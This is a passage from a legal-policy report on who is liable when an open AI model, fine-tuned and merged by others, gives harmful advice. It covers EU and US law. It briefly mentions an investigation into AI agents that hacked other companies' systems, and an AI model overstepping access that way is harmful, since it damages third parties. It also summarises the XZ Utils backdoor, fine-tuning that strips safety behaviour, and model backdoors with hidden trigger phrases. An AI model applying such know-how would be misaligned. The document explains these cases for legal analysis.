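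Ojewale and colleagues have written free software for keeping such trails and want organisations to use shared identifiers, so that an investigator can follow a model from one organisation to the next. A company like C could reasonably do this. B almost certainly wouldn't, but could write a line naming the parent model and its checksum.

### Which links in the case could be proved?

The customer's lawyer would begin with C, because only C's logs can show which version of the product answered her question and what instructions and filters it used. If C kept no logs and has since updated the model, nobody can be sure that tests on the current version apply to the advice she received.

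Even without C's cooperation, the lawyer could probably show that C's product descends from A's model by sending prompts to the product and testing its replies. The main doubts are whether the tests work on a merged model and whether C's filters interfere with the replies.

Proving that C used B's version is easy with C's records but harder without them. People usually make merges with a program that reads a short recipe listing the parent models and their proportions. A simple average involves no randomness, so anyone with the recipe, both parents and the same software can repeat the merge and compare the result with C's file. A match is nearly conclusive evidence that C used B's version. If the recipe is lost, the investigator can try to estimate the proportions from the weights. If the other parent is lost too, the investigator may be able to show only that B's version was probably one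 of the parents.

The link from B to A is easier to establish because both files are public, so an investigator can compare them directly even if B never named a parent. Tests can also show that B's version gives fewer warnings than A's, but no one can prove that B trained on examples with the caveats removed unless B published or kept those examples.

B's identity is the hardest part of the chain to establish. The platform can identify the account that uploaded the file and perhaps the email address the person registered with. None of the methods for tracing models can connect that account to a person.

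## Who is liable for free software, and does the same hold for models?

If the customer's lawyer does find B, B will probably answer that the licence excludes all liability. Almost every free software licence has an "as is" clause to this effect, and people who publish models have mostly copied it. (Free software, also called open-source software, has source code, the text programmers write, that anyone may read, use, change and share.) European lawmakers have recently settled much of the question of who is liable for free software, but they had programs in mind rather than model weights.

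### What the "as is" clause covers

The MIT licence, one of the shortest and most popular, contains two disclaimers. First, the authors supply the software "as is", without a warranty, so they don't promise that it works or suits any purpose. Second, they accept no liability for damage, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort is the law of civil wrongs, such as injuring someone through carelessness. The Apache 2.0 licence, which EleutherAI used for GPT-J, makes an exception for liability that the law does not let anyone exclude. It also lets a company sell its own warranty on the software, but the company must then protect the original contributors from any resulting claims against them.

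These terms work reasonably well between the author and the person who took the software, because that person accepted them in return for a free copy. C's customer never accepted them and has probably never heard of A's licence, and two parties generally can't agree to take away a third person's right to sue. She would still need grounds for suing A or B, usually negligence, so she would have to show that they owed her a duty of care and that their breach of it caused her injury.

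Some disclaimers fail even against people who accepted them. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, but someone who gives a thing away is normally liable to the recipient only for intent and gross negligence. Many German lawyers treat free software as a gift, so a volunteer there may have some protection against users' claims even without a disclaimer.

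### How foundations got a category of their own

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The draft exempted free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but it counted paid technical support, which funds many free projects, as a sign of commercial activity. Foundations that look after widely used code feared they would have the same duties as a company selling a finished product. Free-software organisations warned of a "chilling effect", according to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*.

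OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026), from a British industry body for open technology, describes the eighteen-month campaign that followed. The Linux Foundation, Eclipse, Apache, and the Python and Rust communities led it, with help from GitHub. Lawmakers responded by creating the open-source software steward, a category with much lighter duties. OpenUK calls this the first time major legislation anywhere recognised non-commercial open-source organisations.

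Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive and a former lawyer, objected to the first draft partly because rules on recalling products do not fit standard open-source licences, which let people share the code for ever. The same is true of published weights.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), puts most duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Before selling the product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks and check the components that came from others, including free software that nobody sold. It must then fix security faults for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. If it finds a fault in someone else's component, it must tell the component's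 maintainer and share any fix it has written. If attackers are exploiting a fault, the manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of it to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

A steward is an organisation with legal personality, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has written a guide to the steward's duties. In practice, a steward needs a published policy and a contact point for fault reports, and must answer officials' questions and report some exploited faults and serious incidents. An authority can order a steward to correct its failings but cannot fine it, and according to the Act's recitals, or introductory notes, member states should not impose other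 financial penalties either.

| Role | Main duties | Highest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, checks on components, fixes, reports | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Reports: 11 September 2026; the rest: 11 December 2027 |
| Steward | Security policy, cooperation, some reports | None | 11 December 2027 |
| Individual who publishes software without making money from it | None | None | – |
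| Contributor to someone else's free software | None | None | – |

Stewards must start reporting later than manufacturers because the article that creates their reporting duties does not apply until December 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its website for manufacturers' reports on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Products placed on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them later, but manufacturers must already report exploited faults in them.

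The Commission published its final guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the people responsible for a project are those who publish the software and have primary control over its development and releases. Someone who only contributes code has no duties, however much of it ends up in the product.

It is harder to say when free software becomes commercial. Charging for the software makes it commercial, and so does requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. A donation link does not, even if donations exceed costs, unless users in effect have to donate to get access. Brock worried that the Act would cover individuals who give their code away and earn a living from services around it. Under the guidance, offering paid support as a separate option does not by itself make the software commercial,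 which mostly resolves this worry. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Act's recitals list support fees above cost among the possible signs of commercial activity.

None of these rules compensates an injured person. They create duties that public authorities enforce, and the fines do not go to victims.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Victims have to rely on a second law, which the EU adopted on the same day in October 2024. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces one from 1985 and keeps its principle of strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date.

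The new Directive ends years of argument among lawyers about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 rules. In the text that the legal database Lexaris publishes, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or as an online service, and courts should treat software developers, specifically including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers.

The Directive excludes free software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is not exempt. According to the recitals, if the free component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteers. The Directive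 also bars the company from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, even though the company has to accept the free component "as is".

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

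Bad advice is a harder case, because information is not a product under the Directive. In 2021, applying the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. C could argue that its assistant also only gave wrong advice. The argument is weaker for C, because its software's function is to compose answers, whereas a wrong sentence does not change the newspaper as an object. C would probably lose, but no court has yet decided the point under the new Directive.

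### Should volunteers have this protection?

Someone who gives code away earns nothing from it to pay for insurance or damages, and can't know everything strangers will do with it. The company selling the finished product chose the component, knows what the product is for, and can include the cost of insurance in the price. Making volunteers liable could also reduce security, because if a legal threat persuades a project's main developer to quit, there may be nobody left to fix the next fault. OpenUK cites a Linux Foundation study of the most widely used open-source libraries, which found that in 17% of them a single developer made more than 80% of the recorded changes.

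The objection is that the companies get their components free and the volunteers' security work goes unpaid. XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found in most versions of the Linux operating system, shows the danger. For years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to accept help. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had been sending useful patches, and Collin gradually gave him control over releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached several test versions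 of Linux but few systems in everyday use.

Making Collin liable would not have helped, because someone had deceived him and he was already short of time. It is fairer to ask why so few of the many companies that relied on his work helped him with it. From December 2027, the Act will partly address this by making any company that sells a product containing XZ Utils responsible for the security of the whole product.

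Yet the checks lawmakers suggested might not have caught Jia Tan. The Act's recitals list four that a manufacturer might carry out on a component. It can look for the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. It can also check that the component gets regular security updates, search public databases for known faults, or run further security tests. XZ Utils had no CE marking because it was a free project. It did get regular updates, but some came from the attacker. The backdoor was in no database until Freund found it, so only further testing could have revealed it.

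The Act also requires companies to share their fixes with maintainers, but it does not require them to pay maintainers. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes for certifying the security of free software, and a company that relies on a component could pay for its certification. Meanwhile, OpenUK reports that AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have uncovered thousands of critical faults, more than even well-funded projects can keep up with. The volunteers' protection from lawsuits is worth keeping, but it does not give them time to deal with reports of these faults.

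Brock objects more broadly that lawmakers treat software as a manufactured good, even though its developers never stop changing it. That objection would be strong if liability depended only on a program's condition on the day of sale, but under the new rules a manufacturer can also be liable for damage that results from its failure to provide a security update.

### Are weights software?

Brock's objection hardly applies to weights, which usually stay exactly as their developer published them. But it is less clear that weights are software. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, by another law firm, BCLP, reads this broadly, as covering all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on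 the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) is narrower. It describes computer code as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which a computer must first translate or interpret.

Weights are numbers that a program uses in its calculations, so they are neither a program nor a book. The same program can often run a different model with different weights. But it produces nothing useful without weights, and anyone who changes them changes what it does. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, because they are functional. On liability, that argument favors the side that would treat weights like software, since the more functional they are, the more they resemble a program rather than a book.

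The question hardly matters for C, because C sells the weights together with the program that runs them, and the whole is plainly software. It matters more for a collective that publishes only weights, because the collective could be a steward only if its model counted as free software, which requires public source code. Nobody has settled what a model's source code is. It might be the training program, the training data, the weights or all of them.

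The licence is a second obstacle. It has to give everyone the right to use the software, and by the Commission's draft, users must be able to do so without undue restriction. BLOOM's licence, with its 13 forbidden uses, probably fails that test. So a collective that restricts harmful uses may lose the Act's assurance that giving free software away is not a commercial activity. It would not become a manufacturer for that reason alone, because an unpaid group of volunteers is hardly in business, but a company that gave away a model under the same licence might. (The AI Act has an open-source exemption of its own, with different conditions.)

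Courts could also decide either way on whether the Product Liability Directive covers model weights. The Directive excludes "mere source code" as information, and the Commission's draft goes further and treats computer code by itself as outside the Directive. A developer could argue that a file of weights is excluded too. But the Directive covers digital manufacturing files, such as the template for a 3D-printed part, and those are data rather than programs.

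### Can a company check and repair a model as it would a library?

Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines, correct them, and publish the changes for others to read. People could inspect even the XZ backdoor this way once Freund knew where to look, and Linux distributors could remove it by returning to an earlier version. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in binary files that looked like test data, because people seldom examine those. A file of model weights consists entirely of numbers that are similarly unreadable.

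A developer can try to train a fault out of a model, but further training may unintentionally change other behaviour. Corrections are also harder to pass on than in software. If A's model were a library, C could usually swap in the corrected file and rebuild its product. With a model, B would have to repeat the fine-tuning on A's corrected weights, C would have to repeat the merge, and both would have to test the result. Sharing a fix with the maintainer would help less than it does in software, because new weights for C's merged model do not repair A's.

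C could more simply leave the weights alone and add a filter that attaches a warning to any answer about drain cleaners. The filter would protect C's customers, but not others who use B's version.

The four checks on components are even less useful for models. B's version has no CE marking and perhaps no updates, and the public databases mostly list faults in programs, so the only check left is testing. Testing a model is easier than testing a library in one respect, because the tester doesn't need to be a programmer to ask a model about drain cleaners. But a good answer to one wording does not guarantee a good answer to another, and a backdoor may respond only to a phrase that the tester would never think of.

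Manufacturers must also keep a list of their product's components, but the list need only cover the components they used directly. If models count as components, C would have to list B's version and the other parent but not A's original. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from G7 countries published a fuller, voluntary framework for AI, which OpenUK says covers a model's provenance and the properties of its datasets.

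The reasons for protecting volunteers therefore apply to models about as well as to programs. With models, it is less safe to assume that the seller can look after what the volunteers made, since C can't read its components and may be unable to repair them. That gives C a reason to test more or to choose a better-documented model, but it doesn't seem a good reason to shift liability to A, which can't read the weights either and doesn't know what C is selling.

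### What this means for A, B and C

Assume that C first sold the assistant in the EU after 9 December 2026. C is the manufacturer, so the customer can claim under the Directive without proving that C was careless. C can't reduce what it owes her by showing that B's fine-tuning contributed. In most member states, C could avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but asking the assistant one question about mixing chemicals might well have revealed it.

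The Cyber Resilience Act adds little to her case because it is about faults that an attacker could exploit, and nobody attacked the assistant. EU rules on general product safety cover other dangers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers C's assistant if customers install it as an app, including the part that runs on C's server, but probably not if they only use it through a website.

After paying the customer, C might try to recover some of the money from A and B. But C downloaded their models under licences with an "as is" clause, which excluded liability to anyone who accepted the licence. Unlike the customer, C is bound by that clause.

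A's members have no duties under the Act, because they gave the model away and a group without legal personality cannot be a steward. The Directive does not cover them either. The customer could still sue them for negligence under national law, but she would have to persuade a court that volunteers owed a duty of care to a stranger who used someone else's product. A's test results would help its defence, because the model usually gave the warning in those tests. If A also ran a paid online version of the model, it would be the manufacturer of that version and liable for its defects.

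Under both laws, someone who substantially changes a model and sells the result becomes a manufacturer. B changed the model substantially but gave it away, so this rule does not apply. A negligence claim against B would be stronger than one against A, because B trained the model on answers without caveats and did not check the effect. She would still have to find out who B is.

So her compensation depends almost entirely on C, a small company that the Directive does not require to carry insurance. Member states can choose whether to set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent. If C goes bankrupt and her country has no such scheme, she will probably bear the cost of the injury herself.

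## Whom does the EU AI Act make responsible?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, mostly creates duties that apply before anything goes wrong, whereas liability law determines who pays after the customer has been hurt. One chapter of the Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other developers can build into many products. A, B and C therefore each need to know whether they count as providers.

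The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest answer. The Commission published a draft in July 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), and adopted the guidelines that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and will follow the guidelines when it does.

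In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems and banned systems that make sexual deepfakes. It did not change the definitions that matter here, judging by the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When is a free model "on the market"?

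A provider is a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. So a volunteer can be the provider of a free model, but only if giving it away is a commercial activity.

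The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. The example doesn't repeat the condition about commercial activity, but the Commission says to read its examples together with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit can meet that test, depending on how regularly it supplies products, what they are and what it intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

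By that standard, B is probably not a provider. A has a good argument that it isn't one either, because it has no income and has published one model. EleutherAI is a harder case, because it has paid staff and has published models for years. Covenant AI is a company, so it could not plausibly claim that its release was a hobby.

A footnote in the guidelines is a little more encouraging for volunteers. After a public consultation, the Commission changed the amount of training that makes a model count as general-purpose. It decided that some of its earlier examples, smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But it set a size limit rather than exempting the makers of such models, so a large volunteer model gets no benefit.

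The Act also excludes models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A could not easily rely on this exclusion after inviting everyone to download its model for any use. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would apply to A's training run but not to the model's release.

If A is not a provider, it is unclear who is. In a similar case in the guidelines, a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model there, and a company that builds the model into a product for the EU anyway counts as the model's provider. The guidelines give no example of a developer that falls outside the definition because it is not in business. If the Commission applied the same reasoning here, C would have to summarise training data it has never seen. Otherwise, nobody would be required to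 summarise that data.

### The coordinator, the group and the host

The European Commission gives the example of a collaboration or consortium that has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the group itself might be, and this has to be assessed case by case.

The example applies well to shared training. Covenant AI chose the training text, wrote the rules for accepting updates and published the result, so it is the natural provider of Covenant-72B, rather than the people who lent their chips.

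BigScience is a harder case. It released BLOOM under its own name, which suggests that the group is responsible. An informal group may count as an "other body" under the AI Act, whereas an open-source software steward under the Cyber Resilience Act must have legal personality. But the Commission could not easily question a group that has dispersed, or collect a fine from it. Hugging Face supplied full-time staff, dealt with the supercomputer's administrators and, according to Linåker and colleagues, had the final say. The Commission would therefore have both a legal argument and a practical reason for treating the company as the coordinator.

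A has no company behind it. If the Commission looked for a coordinator, it might find only the member who ran the meetings and owned the upload account. An individual can be a provider, so that person could end up with duties the others assumed they all shared. A collective can avoid this by deciding beforehand which organisation will publish the model.

In another of the Commission's examples, a party that develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else remains the provider. Hosting millions of models therefore doesn't make Hugging Face their provider. If it is the provider of BLOOM, that is because it helped make the model.

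### Which models the rules cover

Ordinarily, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

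The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training exceeded that threshold, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer operations might qualify.

A provider has further duties if its model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that level. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model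 from theft.

For some large language models that use all their weights on every token, the guidelines accept a rule of thumb: six operations per weight per token. About two of these operations process the token, and about four work out the correction to the weights. The estimates below use this rule, except for the Pluralis figure, which the company reported. Marin's model uses only some of its weights on each token, so its estimate includes only those. It also assumes that Marin completes the planned run.

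| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10²³? | One third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | No | – |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No | – |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | Yes | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 8.3 × 10²³ |

Even the largest open projects train their models with well under 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so they have duties about documents and data but no duty under this chapter to test whether their models are safe.

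### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

The last column of the table matters to people like B. The Act does not specify when someone who changes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

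Suppose A's model is the size of BLOOM, with 176 billion weights and 366 billion training tokens:

A's training ≈ 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³

B's limit ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

If B's fine-tuning took 10²² operations, it used under 3% as many as A's training, so B is not a provider. Even 10²² is a high estimate, because it corresponds to about 9.5 billion tokens, far more than a hobbyist is likely to collect. The guidelines also allow an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One Nvidia H100 running at half its top speed would take about 5,600 hours to perform 10²² operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, B would have spent about $11,000, and would need to spend about $145,000 to reach the limit.

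C's merge uses even less compute. Averaging two sets of 176 billion weights takes about half a trillion operations, and the threshold is roughly 240 billion times higher.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation training the original model took, the limit is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For a BLOOM-sized model, this substitute is about a quarter of the limit that would apply if the original's computation were known. Upstream developers can therefore help modifiers by publishing how many tokens they trained on.

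A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including testing and notification.

### Five fine-tunes in a row

The rule works badly for long derivation chains. Suppose five strangers fine-tune A's model one after another, each starting from the previous version and using 10% as much computation as A did. Together they train on about 183 billion tokens of new data and add 50% to A's computation, well over the limit of a third, but none of them comes close to it alone. If each compares their work with the version they downloaded, the later shares are even smaller, because the computation behind that version includes the earlier fine-tuning.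 The fifth person's share would be 10/140, or about 7%.

Nobody would then have to summarise the new data or explain how they had respected copyright in it. Any documents A had to write would describe a model that has since changed a great deal.

The guidelines don't cover successive changes by different people. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still find that the final model differs significantly from A's. But it would then have to decide who the provider is. The fourth fine-tune takes the total past a third, but it seems arbitrary to give the person who made it duties that the first three escaped by doing the same thing earlier. Adding the changes together would be much fairer if a single developer had divided one large modification into five uploads.

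Oddly, all five strangers would become providers if A had published too little for anyone to estimate its training compute. Each fine-tune takes 3.9 × 10²² operations, which is below the real limit of 1.3 × 10²³ but above the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²² that would then apply.

### How merged weights count

An annex to the guidelines requires anyone who estimates the cumulative training compute of a merged model to include the computation that trained the weights they combined. C therefore can't claim that its model took only half a trillion operations to make.

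This cumulative total is for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. If both of C's parent models descend from A's, and each took a further 10²² operations, the total is about 4.1 × 10²³ if C counts A's training once, or 7.9 × 10²³ if C counts it once for each parent. Both are far below 10²⁵. It is unclear from the annex which count is right, and for larger merges it could matter. Someone who merged 26 such fine-tunes and counted A's training 26 times would pass 10²⁵, with a real total of about 6.5 × 10²³. Counting shared training once is surely the sensible reading, since the computers did the work only once.

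For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the computation that directly contributes to changes in the weights. C's merge adds almost none, so C is not the provider of a new model. If the Commission instead counted all the training behind the second parent as part of C's modification, the total computation would be three times the limit, and C would become a provider by running a short program. The text of the annex favours the narrower reading in C's case.

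### Does computation measure the right thing?

The European Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. It chose compute because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. Setting the limit for modifiers relative to the original model's compute treats large and small models alike, since training on the same new data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission also expects that anyone who adds a third to a model's training compute will have changed the model noticeably and used enough new data that others will want to know about it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission reasons that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

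It concedes that few modifications reach the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as an advantage because modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so most developers can build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

Sara Hooker objected to such thresholds in 2024, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them the same year, but as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

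The experiments on fine-tuning favour Hooker's position in the case of modifiers. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to make a model comply with most of the harmful requests they tested. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on A's model would take about one seven-millionth of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold.

But a better measure of change would not necessarily cover B's fine-tuning either. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing warnings about household chemicals probably changed none of these. The more basic problem, at least for accidents like the customer's, is that the rules for ordinary models include no test of whether a modification made the model less safe.

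The narrower count may also miss modifications that make a model more capable. When developers train a model on its own best attempts at problems, generating those attempts can take most of the computation but arguably does not "directly" change the weights. The cumulative count for models with systemic risk does include private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. If a crowd improved an existing ordinary model this way, little of its work might count, even if it did a great deal.

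### What the open-source exemption removes

A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for downstream companies or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission points out that this is because a published model may reveal little about its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

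To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. It can't charge for access or, in general, require personal data in exchange. It may sell support as long as users don't have to buy it. The rule on personal data could affect a collective that asks people to identify themselves before downloading. The Commission allows safety checks on users, provided that they don't discriminate unfairly and that the collective uses the data only for security. A could therefore have kept a record of users that might later help to find B, but could not have sold their data.

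The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The guidelines seem inconsistent on restrictions like those in BLOOM's Responsible AI Licence. Their explanation of the right to use a model says the licence should impose no restrictions except to ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. A later passage permits specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

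The two passages are consistent if the later one is an exception to the earlier one. Each clause of BLOOM's licence would then need checking. Its bans on exploiting minors and on predicting who will commit a crime look like the kind of restriction the exception allows. The ban on giving medical advice is more doubtful because it covers harmless as well as dangerous advice, and so is the general ban on breaking the law, because it is not very specific. The provider might lose the exemption over a single unacceptable clause, since the Commission says a licence is not open-source if any of the four rights is missing.

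A collective that tries to prevent misuse takes a legal risk that it could avoid by permitting all uses. Its licence could also count as open-source under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the second Act, the assessment includes whether users face undue restriction.

Losing the exemption would have some safety benefit, because A would have to tell companies like C about the model's design, data and limits. The exemption is based on the assumption that openness already gives them this information, but the model cards on Hugging Face suggest that it often doesn't.

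### What A, B and C have to do

Assume that A's release counts as commercial and that C's assistant went on sale in December 2026.

| | Position under the Act | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of a general-purpose model | A copyright policy and a summary of training content; also documentation, and a representative if A is outside the EU, unless A's licence qualifies for the exemption |
| B | Not a provider | None |
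| Hugging Face | Host of A's and B's models | None as a provider |
| C | Provider of an AI system, but not of the model | Telling users they are dealing with a machine; marking generated text so that software can recognise it |

If A published its model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain these older models. If information about the training data no longer exists, a provider may say so and explain why. This will help collectives that have lost members, as long as someone remains who can write the explanation.

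C's duties come from the Act's rules on AI systems, which are finished products rather than models. A cleaning assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so C should not face the stricter requirements, including the Act's duty to report serious injuries. C must tell the customer that she is talking to a machine, but the Act does not require C to test the assistant's answers about drain cleaners before she uses it.

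Only one duty in the table might have prevented the accident, the duty to summarise the fine-tuning data, and nobody had it. If B had been required to write such a summary, C might have learned that the caveats were missing, although a summary that gave only the source of the examples would not have helped.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A has no turnover, so its maximum fine is €15 million, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

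The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The best-known investigation concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies' systems. It is the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

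Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Some argue that its exclusion for research and testing covers what happens before a model's release. If they are right, the Commission would have little authority over a volunteer group's training run until the group published the weights.

Volunteers are unlikely to be the first priority for enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is a small staff for the millions of models on Hugging Face, so an investigation of a small collective would probably have to begin with a complaint.

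*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three new complaint channels: one for the public, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on a model and believe its provider has broken the rules. C could use the third channel against A if A had published no summary of its training content. C could not use it to complain about missing documentation if A's licence qualified for the exemption, or to complain about B, because B is not a provider.

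The customer can complain about A through the public channel, though the AI Office can't award her compensation. A complaint about C's product would normally go to a national authority, because the AI Office supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model only when the same company provides both the model and the system. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

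## Whom can American law reach?

If the accident had happened in the United States, the customer would rely mainly on state tort law, which judges have developed case by case. She would still sue C. But if C had no money, her lawyer would consider suing the people whose work C built on, which would raise the question of whether she could collect from A's volunteers personally. Federal courts in California have faced a similar question since 2022, in lawsuits over groups that run financial software together online.

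### Partnerships and associations

People who work together without registering a company may still have formed a general partnership. This happens when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they signed nothing and didn't intend to become partners. Each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts, so someone who wins a judgment can collect the whole sum from whichever partner has money, and that partner can then ask the others to contribute.

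An unincorporated association is a looser arrangement, in which members agree to pursue a common lawful purpose, as in a choir or a residents' group. It need not make a profit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025), an article by three lawyers, people can create an association inadvertently, and its members don't all have to be identifiable. A claimant can often sue the association in its own name. Whether the members must also pay depends on the state and on what the association does.

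The California cases are about decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members hold digital tokens that give them votes, and programs on a blockchain carry out many of the decisions. Like A, a DAO often has no registered legal form and members who know one another only online, but unlike A it usually handles a great deal of money.

### bZx, Ooki and Lido

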